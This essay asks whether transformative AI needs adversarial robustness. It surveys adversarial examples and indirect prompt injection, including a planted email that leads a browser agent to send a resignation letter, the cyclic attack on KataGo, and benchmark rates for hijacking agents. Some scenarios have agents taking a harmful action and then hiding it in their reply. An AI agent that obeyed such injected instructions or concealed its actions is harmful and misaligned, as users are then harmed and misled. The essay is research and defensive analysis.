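# Whether transformative AI requires adversarial robustness

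## What the question asks

Adversarial robustness is how well an AI system keeps working when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Neural networks, the learned programs behind almost all of today's AI, can do very well on ordinary inputs and still fail on inputs prepared by an attacker. Researchers first described this weakness in image classifiers in 2013, and nobody has removed it.

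Some people conclude that AI can't transform much until it is no longer easy to fool. Others expect it to take over much of research, or even most paid work, while it still has this weakness. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly because they mean different things by "transformative" and "requires".

### Two attacks

An image classifier uses the brightness values of an image's pixels to compute a score for each possible label, then outputs the label with the highest score. An attacker who has a copy of the network can calculate how a slight change to each pixel would affect those scores. Slightly changing thousands of pixels, each in the direction that favors a wrong label, can be enough to change the output. The altered image is an adversarial example. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards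 and Technology, defines the term as an input that resembles the original by some measure of distance but changes the model's prediction to one of the attacker's choosing. One of its examples is a stop sign that a vision system classifies as a speed limit sign. An attacker without a copy of the network can sometimes find adversarial examples by submitting images and observing the outputs.

Prompt injection is an attack on language models that requires no calculus. The attacker hides instructions in content that an AI agent will read, such as a web page or an email, to turn the agent against its user. (An agent here is a language model that can act, for example by clicking, typing or sending email.) Vassilev and colleagues call this attack indirect prompt injection because the attacker never addresses the model directly.

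OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a case from the company's own testing of Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent. An automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox containing instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Later, the user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. While working on this, the agent found the email, followed its instructions, and sent the resignation letter instead of writing the reply. OpenAI then used the attack to harden Atlas.

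The agent could go wrong in this way because a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email as one stream of tokens (words or pieces of words), and all it does with that stream is predict the next token. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares this with an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form on a website. Programmers can prevent that attack by sending the command and the contents of the form to the database separately, so that the database never runs the contents as a command. A language model has no such separate channel. Developers can put markers around untrusted text, train the model to give priority to their own instructions, or scan for attacks. These measures make a hijacking less likely, but they don't change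 the fact that the underlying technology has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever stop prompt injection as completely as programmers can stop the database attack. This is an expert's judgement about current models, not a proof about all possible ones.

### Average case and worst case

Both attacks work because a system can perform far better on typical inputs (average-case performance) than on the most damaging inputs an attacker can find (worst-case performance). For a classifier *f*, average-case accuracy is the share of images *x* for which *f*(*x*) equals the true label *y*. Worst-case accuracy is the share for which *f*(*x* + δ) = *y* for every change δ the attacker is allowed to make, so an image counts as misclassified if even one such δ causes an error.

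*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR AI, gives figures for DiffPure, one of the best defences of its time. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, a classifier with this defence got 74% of unaltered images right, but only 43% when an attacker could shift each pixel by up to 4 steps on a brightness scale of 255. The 43% is an upper limit, because testers can't try every allowed change to an image. They run the best attack they have, and a better one might lower the figure.

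Average scores also mislead because attackers don't choose inputs at random. Suppose an agent handles 999 of 1,000 ordinary emails correctly, but the remaining one makes it forward the user's tax documents to a stranger. An attacker who finds that email can send it to every user of the agent, and the high average then doesn't protect them.

Rare accidents are a separate problem from adversarial attacks, and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) treats them separately. For example, a self-driving car may meet a stop sign that a traffic officer is holding upside down, which the car should disregard. This case is hard, but the officer isn't trying to cause a crash and won't try a different sign if the car responds correctly. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and keeps changing the attack until it works.

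A system is exploitable if an attacker can make it fail using the resources they have. Robustness is therefore a matter of degree. FAR AI's researchers set a deliberately low bar. They would consider the problem solved once no practical exploit could lead to catastrophe, even if attackers could permanently trick AI systems into giving them 10% more in a trade. A bank would presumably want a stricter standard. Anyone who claims that transformative AI requires robustness should therefore say how much it requires.

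### What would count as transformative

The term comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that was deciding in 2016 how seriously to take advanced AI. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defines transformative AI roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He grants that this leaves a great deal to judgement, and adds a longer definition that AI can satisfy in any of three ways:

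- It can fulfil all the functions of human scientists in developing some other technology, which then becomes the main driver of such a transition.
- It can perform, unaided and at about the cost of employing people, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of the world's wages.
- It can drive the transition directly, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might.

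Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, told Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that transformative AI makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every 2.5 years instead of every 25. Annual growth rises from about 2.8% to about 32%. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* restates her threshold as growth in gross world product of roughly 20 to 30% a year, which doubles the world economy in 2.6 to 3.8 years.

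*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), among others, objects that it is far from obvious what it would mean for advances in AI to cause change on the scale of the industrial revolution. Putting a number on the change helps with this objection, but it also makes the test harder to pass. AI that replaced workers who earn more than half the world's wages, but produced no more than they had, would meet Karnofsky's condition about jobs and fail Cotra's condition about growth.

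Neither definition depends on how the system works internally. Karnofsky allows for transformative systems that lack many human abilities. Cotra expected that such a system might be superhuman at some tasks, "have gaps" at others, and be somewhat less capable than a human overall. So both definitions allow a transformative system that a stranger can fool. Any requirement of robustness has to come from the work the system would do.

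The work differs a great deal between the two main routes to transformation. Research automation means AI systems doing most of the work of AI research, or of science generally. Economy-wide automation means AI systems doing most paid work, including work that deals with strangers. (Surveillance and weapons fit neither route very well, and they routinely face determined opponents.) The need for robustness depends on how much of the work consists of exposed tasks, in which the system must act on input that a hostile outsider can influence. Screening job applications is an exposed task because a candidate could, in David C's example, hide a line of text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. An AI system that runs experiments on a company's own computers is less exposed, because it mostly reads code and results that the company produced.

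Research is partly exposed to outsiders, because researchers read papers and install software that strangers wrote. A system in training may also learn to exploit weaknesses in its grader (the program, model or person that scores its work) with no outsider involved. Still, a laboratory can limit its exposure to outsiders far more than an agent that serves the public can, so the answer for research may differ from the answer for the economy.

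### Two senses of "requires"

In the practical sense, transformative AI requires robustness because nobody could trust exploitable systems with the work. David C advises developers that a system may not be a good use of a language model if its security cannot tolerate the risk that remains after all precautions. OpenAI writes that agents must be "resilient to the kinds of manipulation the open web enables" to become trusted partners in everyday tasks. Yet the company, which has a browser agent to promote, concedes that prompt injection, like scams, is unlikely ever to be fully solved. In *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, Nolan (2025) reported that this concession raised doubts about whether AI agents can ever operate safely across the open web.

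In practice, automating a given job requires adversarial robustness when the expected losses from attacks exceed the value of automating it. Those losses depend on how often attacks succeed and how much an agent can do before somebody stops it. David C's advice is conditional because some uses can tolerate the remaining risk.

In the diagnostic sense, exploitability is a symptom of missing understanding. A vision system that classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign after a few small changes may never have had the concept of a stop sign, only some pattern that usually accompanies one. On this view, average-case scores overstate what the system has learned, and transformative work would need the understanding it lacks. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* sets out a version of the argument in which contemporary systems provide only a "facsimile of intelligence",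 transformative AI is probably many decades away, and many of the robustness problems disappear on their own once systems are truly intelligent. FAR AI's researchers found this plausible on its face but were deeply uncertain about it. They point out that humans may also have adversarial examples, which nobody has found because experiments on people are expensive and brains are hard to inspect. They also expected the argument to appeal most to people who already thought transformative AI was a long way off. If so, its popularity with that group is weak evidence for it.

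Someone can accept either sense and reject the other. If an engineer removes an agent's ability to send email, the attacker with the resignation letter gets nothing, which reduces the practical worry. The diagnostic worry remains, because the model understands no more than before. A system might also understand its work well and still be too easy to deceive for anyone to give it unsupervised access to a bank account.

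The diagnostic argument also requires showing that exploitable systems lack something transformative work depends on. Showing that they have some gap isn't enough, because AI can have gaps and still be transformative.

### Three positions

One position is that transformative AI does not need robustness. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* roughly supports this as a prediction, since it holds that capabilities may well stay ahead of robustness and that transformative systems are therefore likely to be exploitable. Its contributors gave only a 20% chance to a solution arriving first. Part of their evidence is a Go program that plays at a superhuman level but still loses to an opponent trained to exploit it. Most of the paper is about how exploitable AI could defeat attempts to make AI safe. AI that transformed the world would still count as transformative if attackers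 could hijack it, though that world might be very dangerous.

Another position is that autonomous agents dealing with strangers need adversarial robustness, and that transformation requires such agents. People who hold it can accept that exploitable AI is an excellent tool under supervision. But they claim that growth at Cotra's pace would take agents that buy, hire and negotiate without a person checking each step, and that attackers would target every one of them. OpenAI's remark about trusted partners supports the claim that such agents need robustness, but doesn't by itself show that transformation depends on them.

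Another view is that only some of the work needs robustness. Exposed tasks would be automated later or left to people while AI took over the rest, which might include enough research to count as transformative under Karnofsky's definition. FAR AI's researchers come close to this view when they discuss protecting early, vulnerable systems from outsiders by training them on a network with no outside connection or in a sandbox with a restricted list of users. They judge the problem "challenging but solvable", but note that isolation becomes awkward if the system needs contact with the wider world to learn. How much this view differs in practice from the one about agents among strangers depends on how much of the transformative work is exposed, which is an empirical question.

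The choice among the three depends first on whether AI can be highly capable without being robust. If it can't, the diagnostic argument holds, and exploitable systems will never be capable enough for the other questions to matter. If it can, the next questions are how often attacks on present agents succeed and what success rate would be tolerable, given that the people who do the work now are exploitable too. Designers may be able to make up part of any shortfall in robustness with permissions, filters and human checks around the model. The remaining questions are what exploitable AI could do in research and what it could do in the wider economy. The date at which to expect transformative AI depends on both answers.

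## Whether a system can be highly capable and still easy to exploit

The diagnostic argument holds that exploitability is a symptom of missing understanding. If that is right, a system that is far better than any human at a task should be hard to fool at that task. The board game Go is a good test because the best programs are much stronger than the best people, the rules make the winner clear, and every game has an opponent trying to make the program fail.

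In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 by 19 grid. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In March 2016, the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) reports that in 2022 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, defeated KataGo, a program stronger than AlphaGo, using a method he had learned from another computer program.

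### The attack on KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, chose KataGo because it was the strongest publicly available Go program and they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. Its neural network assigns a probability to each possible next move and estimates the chance of winning from the current position. KataGo uses both to search through possible continuations before it moves. Without search, it plays about as well as a top-100 European player. With 4,096 visits per move, roughly the number of positions it examines, it is much stronger than any human. It learned by playing against itself, using computing equivalent to more than 15,000 days on a single V100, a data-centre graphics chip.

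The researchers froze a copy of KataGo so it couldn't learn from its losses, then trained a second program (the adversary) to beat it. The adversary started from a random network and learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. When an ordinary Go program looks ahead, it assumes its opponent will play as it would. The adversary instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query that network on any position but couldn't see its weights. A random player would lose every game to the full-strength program and learn little, so training began against early, weak versions. Whenever the adversary won often enough, it moved on to a stronger version or one with more search.

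The first adversary won on a technicality in the scoring rules. KataGo passed its turn in positions where it looked far ahead, the adversary passed too, and this ended the game. Under the computer scoring rules, territory that still has enemy stones in it doesn't count, and KataGo had left a few in its largest area. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and training it took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. One of the researchers conceded in a comment on scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter that this trick was less interesting as Go. The team then barred KataGo from passing early. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program, and the team trained a new adversary against it.

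The new adversary found what the researchers call the cyclic attack, which also wins under human scoring rules. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture. TechSpot's *Human Go player thoroughly beats AI* quotes Pelrine as saying, "As a human, it would be quite easy to spot."

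The cyclic adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search and 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. Further search helped KataGo, but slowly. The adversary still won 82% of 50 games at a million visits per move and 72% of 50 at ten million. Ten million visits is about 2,400 times as much search as 4,096, and a single move at that level takes more than an hour on expensive home hardware. Training the adversary took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

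The adversary beats KataGo even though it is a poor player that amateurs beat, so the team had not just found a more efficient way to train a stronger Go program. Game records in *Human games*, a page on the project's website, show Tony Wang, one of the researchers, beating the first adversary by 314.5 and 253.5 points, which are huge margins in Go. The results therefore run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and ordinary amateurs beat the adversary.

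Game theorists have an exact measure for this weakness. The exploitability of a strategy π is

max over σ of *u*(σ, π) − *v*

where *u*(σ, π) is the average payoff to an opponent who plays σ against it, and *v* is what that opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. An unexploitable strategy scores zero. Go has about 10^172 possible positions, so nobody can compute the maximum, and the win rate of any particular adversary only puts a floor under it. The floor can rise quickly. In an earlier version of the work, Wang, Gleave and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, could claim only that they won more than half of games when KataGo searched enough to be nearly superhuman.

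Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. With no retraining, the cyclic adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but an ordinary player who loses to amateurs would win essentially no games against either program. The attack transferred much better when people used it. Pelrine, a member of the research team, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would beat anyone. Other players have since used the attack against several more programs. Wang and colleagues note that a separate group had meanwhile trained an attack on a private copy of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, and won 65% of games against it at 800 visits.

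### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from cyclic positions. The network learned to handle them, and in one test the original adversary won none of 50 games against a later version that used only 32 visits per move. The researchers then trained the adversary further against these newer networks, using about half the compute of its first training. Its win rate recovered to 47% against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move.

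Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, took this further by testing three defences. The first was the developers' own, which by then used more positions and had run for more than twice as long. For the second, the team trained KataGo against the adversary until KataGo won reliably, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. The third used a different type of network. KataGo's convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and its developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe that fails on large rings. A vision transformer can relate distant points directly, so the team trained one from scratch to play Go, and it reached about the level of the best humans.

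Each defended program then faced newly trained adversaries.

| Defended program | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo with added positions, December 2023 | "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo with added positions, December 2023 | cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo with added positions, May 2024 | cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | cyclic, the last adversary of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
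| KataGo after nine rounds | cyclic, a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | cyclic, the same separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit and then can't make the recapture it needs, because a rule forbids repeating an earlier position. This is odd, because the network's input marks the moves that the rule forbids.

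The defences forced attackers to use more compute than before, and the separately trained adversary had almost no success once the nine-round KataGo was allowed 4,096 visits. Blocking any one known attack also took little compute. In the arms race, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as training against them. But an attacker who moves last needs only one attack that works, and the team always found one, often with a small fraction of the compute used to train the defended program (less than 5% for the separately trained adversary, 26% for the last adversary in the arms race).

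Most of the new attacks were also variations on the old one, with a ring of a different size or different stones inside it. People see little difference between these variations and find them about equally easy to defend against. After losing to the old attack, KataGo trained against rings for months, but it still lost to the new variations.

Changing the architecture helped less than one might have hoped from the suggestion by KataGo's developer. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested networks that mix the two designs against the cyclic adversary. Tseng and colleagues report that one such hybrid was harder to attack than an ordinary network of similar size, but still vulnerable. The remaining cause they suspect is self-play, because an identical opponent has the same blind spot and so never exploits it. In theory, an idealised form of self-play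 leads to an unexploitable strategy, but KataGo's actual training evidently stopped well short of that. Training against a varied population of opponents might work better, but would cost more.

### Whether robustness comes with size and generality

KataGo only plays Go. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, an essay from FAR AI, allows that general, human-level systems might be naturally robust even if narrow superhuman ones aren't. It proposes testing this by measuring how fast robustness improves as models get bigger and comparing that with how fast capability improves. If robustness improves more slowly, the gap between the two will widen as models grow.

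*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* gives figures for image classifiers that suggest a "robustness tax", a loss of capability that comes with making a system robust. In 2022 the best defence with a mathematical guarantee classified 84% of unaltered photographs correctly, a level undefended classifiers had reached four years earlier. If the tax holds generally, the most capable system at any given time will tend to be one whose developers didn't sacrifice capability for robustness. But the essay also notes that pre-training makes image classifiers both more capable and harder to attack. The tax also can't explain the vulnerability of Go systems, where Tseng and colleagues see no fundamental conflict between playing well and being hard to exploit.

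*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) provides the most direct evidence for language models. Without safety training, larger models were harder to attack on some tasks but not on others. With adversarial training (training on attacks that have already worked), larger models needed fewer examples but more total compute to learn a defence, because each example took more compute to process. Attack success rose smoothly with the attacker's compute, with or without this training.

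The paper then compares the two sides. Let *D* be the compute spent on adversarial training and *A* the compute an attacker needs to keep succeeding at the same rate. On a graph with logarithmic scales the relation is roughly a straight line, so that

*A* ∝ *D*^*s*

and for the models studied *s* was below 1. If *s* were 0.5, to pick a number for illustration, a defender who quadrupled the training budget would force the attacker only to double theirs. When both sides double their spending, the attacker comes out ahead.

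This is discouraging for defenders, but in the same experiments, attackers needed more compute against larger models at any given level of defensive compute. If that trend continues, large enough models with adversarial training could eventually take more compute to attack than to defend. No one had tested models that large in this way, so the trend might not hold. It is still the best reason in this literature not to assume that KataGo's problems will persist at every scale.

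*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures how much computing an attacker must spend to get a language model to comply with a harmful request. Across three versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), attacks on larger models took more computing, but resistance did not increase to match, and the benefit of size varied by attack method. These models are small by current standards, so the result is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of how hard a frontier model is to break.

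Like KataGo, language models have trouble with opponents who adapt. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025) tested agents that have to follow a company's rules, such as those on who can get a refund. When simulated customers made no strategic effort to get round the rules, the better defences stayed better over repeated tries. The paper then tested an attack in which several models worked together to study the company's policy and plan how to get round it. Given four tries, this attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against even the strongest defence, and the differences between defences nearly vanished. Testing with only the ordinary customers would have ranked the defences correctly but badly overestimated all of them.

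Many recent language models reason before they answer, which might protect them from exploitation. Wang and colleagues liken KataGo's search to methods that let a language model consider alternatives or criticise its own draft, and they found that search reduced KataGo's losses without eliminating them. The analogy is loose, and search probably helps more in Go because KataGo has exact rules and a definite final score, whereas a language model reasoning about a suspicious email has neither. But the language model may detect that the email is suspicious, while KataGo cannot represent the idea that its opponent is trying to trick it.

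### Whether the capability is real

FAR AI's researchers saw the Go games as a sign that capability can improve faster than robustness, while others took them as evidence that the capability had been overrated.

Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of deep learning, belongs to the second group. He wrote in *David beats Go-liath* that he had always wondered whether AlphaGo "really and deeply understood Go" or relied on massive data without true depth. He linked Pelrine's victory (14 games out of 15) to the errors of chatbots and driverless cars, as cases where deep learning may fail to apply what it has learned to new circumstances. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the KataGo attack, similarly told a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023) that apparently superhuman performance "may sometimes be illusory", because such systems may fail in situations unlike their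 training data.

In support of this "facsimile of intelligence" argument, the FAR AI essay notes that KataGo was already known to have trouble with positions that require careful counting. Cohen suggests why in *The weakness of AI Go programs*. In a fight between large groups, a person counts each group's free spaces and compares the totals, since the order in which the players fill them mostly doesn't matter. A program that looks ahead move by move doesn't recognise this and has to work through exponentially many orders. Cohen concludes that the exploits are severe cases of a systemic limitation and can't simply be patched.

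The argument seems right that KataGo lacks something amateurs have. A LessWrong reply under *Human beats SOTA Go AI by learning an adversarial policy* attributes part of the difference to memory, because human experts who lose to a trick remember it or hear about it, while a frozen program keeps losing until someone retrains it. Nobody can freeze a professional player and practise against her a million times, so the comparison with people is somewhat unfair to KataGo. But memory can't explain the whole difference, because KataGo was retrained on many examples of the trick and learned those examples without learning the general idea.

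The weak step in the argument is inferring from a missing concept that transformative AI is far away. KataGo lacks the concept of a ring that can be captured, and professionals still use it as a playing partner and to analyse their games. It had been in wide use since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues could tell, nobody had exploited either weakness before they did. Three years of ordinary play didn't expose the gap, so it did KataGo's users very little harm. Russell doesn't draw the inference himself. In the testimony where he calls some superhuman performance illusory, he also describes progress in AI capabilities as "extremely rapid". A year later, in *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) said that we have to plan for systems that exceed human capabilities, though people might disagree about when they will arrive.

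A better version of the argument doesn't need an attacker. Research largely involves situations nobody has met before, so a system that fails outside its training data could fail at research even if everyone it dealt with were honest. Go provides little evidence about this because ordinary games between strong players resemble one another. KataGo can go for years without meeting a position that is new in the relevant way, while a research system could hardly avoid new situations. The more direct evidence for this version would be how systems do on problems that are new to them and to their developers. How often an attacker can break them is at best an indirect sign of that.

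Go is a closed game with an opponent, which also limits what the first group can claim. The setting does make the failure more striking, because self-play is practice against an adversary and the attacker can only place stones or pass. If capability didn't bring robustness there, it is hard to see why it would in a web browser. But a closed game also suits attackers. They can run a perfect copy of the victim, play as many games as their computing budget allows, and learn from an unambiguous result, and a single blunder by the victim can decide the game. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. The games show that very high capability in one domain can coexist with an easily exploited weakness, so the diagnostic argument can't be true as a general law. It remains uncertain whether a system that can do most of a scientist's work could also have such a weakness,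 though trends in language models make this more likely.

Most of the bad inferences from this episode come from judging the whole system by one exploit. One example is the title of an online essay, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. The title is right if "superhuman" means that no person can ever win, but wrong if it means playing far better than the best people at ordinary Go, which is the ability that analysts and students of the game rely on. The opposite mistake would have been just as easy in the spring of 2023, when someone who saw the old adversary lose 50 games out of 50 might have declared KataGo fixed.

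Single win rates are misleading in a similar way. Scientific American reported that the final adversary in the nine-round experiment beat KataGo 81% of the time. That was with KataGo limited to 512 search visits per move. The adversary won only 4% of the time when KataGo used 4,096 visits, a setting its users could choose.

Comparing an attacker with an opponent who isn't trying to make the model fail would help show how well the model understands a game. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) makes this comparison using models that learn a board game only by predicting the next move in a sequence. One attacker always picks the legal move after which the model is most likely to answer with an illegal one. Another picks the move that most distorts the board position that researchers can read out of the model's internal activity. A third player makes random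 legal moves. If the model breaks the rules about as often against the random player as against the attackers, its grasp of the game is poor everywhere, and Marcus's doubts would apply in full. If only the attackers can make it fail, it has a blind spot that someone has to search for, like KataGo's.

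## How often present agents can be hijacked

To measure how easily attackers can hijack an agent, researchers use the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that succeed. Published rates for agents in use in 2026 range from zero to over 95%, and much of that spread comes from differences between the tests.

*AutoPI* (2026) describes the basic form of most tests. The tester pairs a job from the user, such as checking an inbox, with a goal for the attacker, such as sending a private file to a stranger. The attacker writes some text, the tester puts it somewhere the agent will read, and a program usually checks whether the agent did what the attacker wanted.

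A success rate from such a test means little unless the reader knows who attacked, how many tries they had, what kind of work the agent was doing and which safeguards it had. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a report on the company's tests of that new model, also covers another of its models, Claude Mythos 5. Attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded 0.45% of the time when it was writing code and 29.7% of the time when it was using a browser. The attackers also differed between the two tests, which may explain part of the gap. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, none of the browser attacks succeeded.

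### Repeated attempts

Gray Swan, a security company that runs contests in attacking AI models, built a test called Agent Red Teaming (ART) from contest entries that had worked on several models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that on this test, a single attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases. The attacker succeeded at least once in 33.6% of cases with ten tries and 63% with a hundred. That was a good result at the time, as rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 had rates as high as 92%.

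If every try had the same chance *p* of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries would be

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each try had an independent 4.7% chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once in 38% of cases with ten tries and 99% with a hundred. The first figure is roughly right, but the second is far too high because some scenarios are much harder to break than others. Suppose 37% of scenarios never break and each try at the others succeeds 7.5% of the time. The average success rate is then 4.7% for one try, 34% for ten and 63% for a hundred, which is almost exactly what Gray Swan found.

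That split is invented, and many others would fit three numbers about as well. In particular, a hundred tries are too few to distinguish a scenario that never breaks from one that breaks once in 100,000 tries. So a more patient attacker might exceed 63%.

The relevant figure depends on the attacker. For someone who wants one company's files and can keep sending emails until one works, it is the figure for a hundred tries, though Anthropic points out that each further try also raises the chance of getting caught. Someone who plants text on a popular web page gets one try at each agent that reads it. At a 4.7% success rate, they would hijack about 470 of 10,000 agents.

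Success rates also depend on the mix of attacks. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 reports two sets of ART results, one for instructions hidden in outside data and one that also includes attacks typed directly to the model. All the success rates were higher in the second set. Anthropic wrote that it was sharing the results to show progress, "not to claim the problem is solved".

### The 2026 public competition

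A much larger set of attacks comes from a three-week public competition that Gray Swan organised with AI developers and with government institutes in Britain and the United States. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and that 8,648 attempts (about 3%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

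In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to look for urgent emails. A planted marketing email gets the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The user sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline.

In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and then wrote a reply that gave no sign of it, since the reply is often all that a user reads. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about half of those. When Opus 4.5 took the harmful action, it concealed it only 24% of the time, which implies that it took the action in roughly 2% of attempts, four times its headline rate.

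Participants broke Opus 4.5 in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, but those successes covered 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results (35%). They broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes kept accumulating at a fairly steady rate for every model, so participants don't seem to have been running out of attacks.

Many successful attacks worked in more than one scenario or on more than one model. One group of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time when the team tried them on the other models, but none of the attacks collected from Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. When the team reran attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally beaten, at least half succeeded again. The low average success rates describe people who are still searching for a working attack,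 so someone who already has one can expect to do far better.

As with KataGo, capability was a poor guide to robustness. Across the 13 models, the correlation between attack success and scores on a test of difficult science questions was weak (−0.31) and not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both score around 85% on that test, but attacks succeeded against Gemini 8.5% of the time and against Kimi 4.8%. Dziemian and colleagues think model family and training matter more than capability.

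They call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, because participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers usually have to guess both. But the bound covers only what attackers know, so a more skilled attacker could still do better. OpenAI rebuilt the competition's environment to test GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it).

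### Comparing one model with the next

Anthropic publishes more hijacking rates than most developers. In the spring of 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat compared documents from four developers. Anthropic had published prompt injection tests for tool use, coding, desktop use and browser use. OpenAI and Meta had each published one kind of test, and Google had published none for its Gemini 3 models.

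Anthropic's tests changed too often for the results to show a trend across its models. In the browser, for example, Anthropic reported an attack success rate of 8.0% for Opus 4.5 without safeguards and 1.4% with its improved safeguards. The rate for Opus 4.8 without safeguards was 31.5%. But the Opus 4.5 test used an automated attacker with 100 attempts in each environment, while the Opus 4.8 test used professional red-teamers, who wrote the attacks and had ten attempts. Nobody can tell from the 8.0% and 31.5% rates which model was easier to hijack.

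The desktop figures have the same problem. Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its failures, never hijacked Opus 4.5 on the desktop when the model reasoned before acting, even with 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic concluded that the test had become too easy and promised to develop stronger attacks. For the next model, Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports desktop attack success rates of 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200, or 57.1% after 200 with safeguards on. In a constrained coding environment, the rate was 0% over 200 attempts. A better attacker may explain much of the jump on the desktop, though Opus 4.6 may also have been worse at resisting attacks.

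The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is much more reliable, because Anthropic ran the same tests on both. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. Both models reasoned before acting. "Probes" are filters that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. "Auto mode" combines probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

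| Surface | Attempts per scenario | Safeguards | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | none | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 0.56% (13 of 40) |
| Coding | 200 | probes | 2.09% (15 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
| Desktop | 200 | none | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 0.54% (1 of 14) |
| Desktop | 200 | probes | 5.11% (8 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
| Browser | 10 | none | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 3.70% (11 of 129) |
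| Browser | 10 | auto mode | 0.08% (1 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

Without safeguards, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 8 to 13 times less often than attacks on Opus 4.8. The coding result probably overstates Opus 5's robustness somewhat, because the attacker, Shade, trained on earlier models and then applied what it learned to the new ones. In the desktop tests, by contrast, Shade trained directly on the test cases.

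The remaining weakness is very uneven across scenarios. On the desktop, 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded (0.54%), all in one of the 14 scenarios. The attacker succeeded about 7.5% of the time in that scenario.

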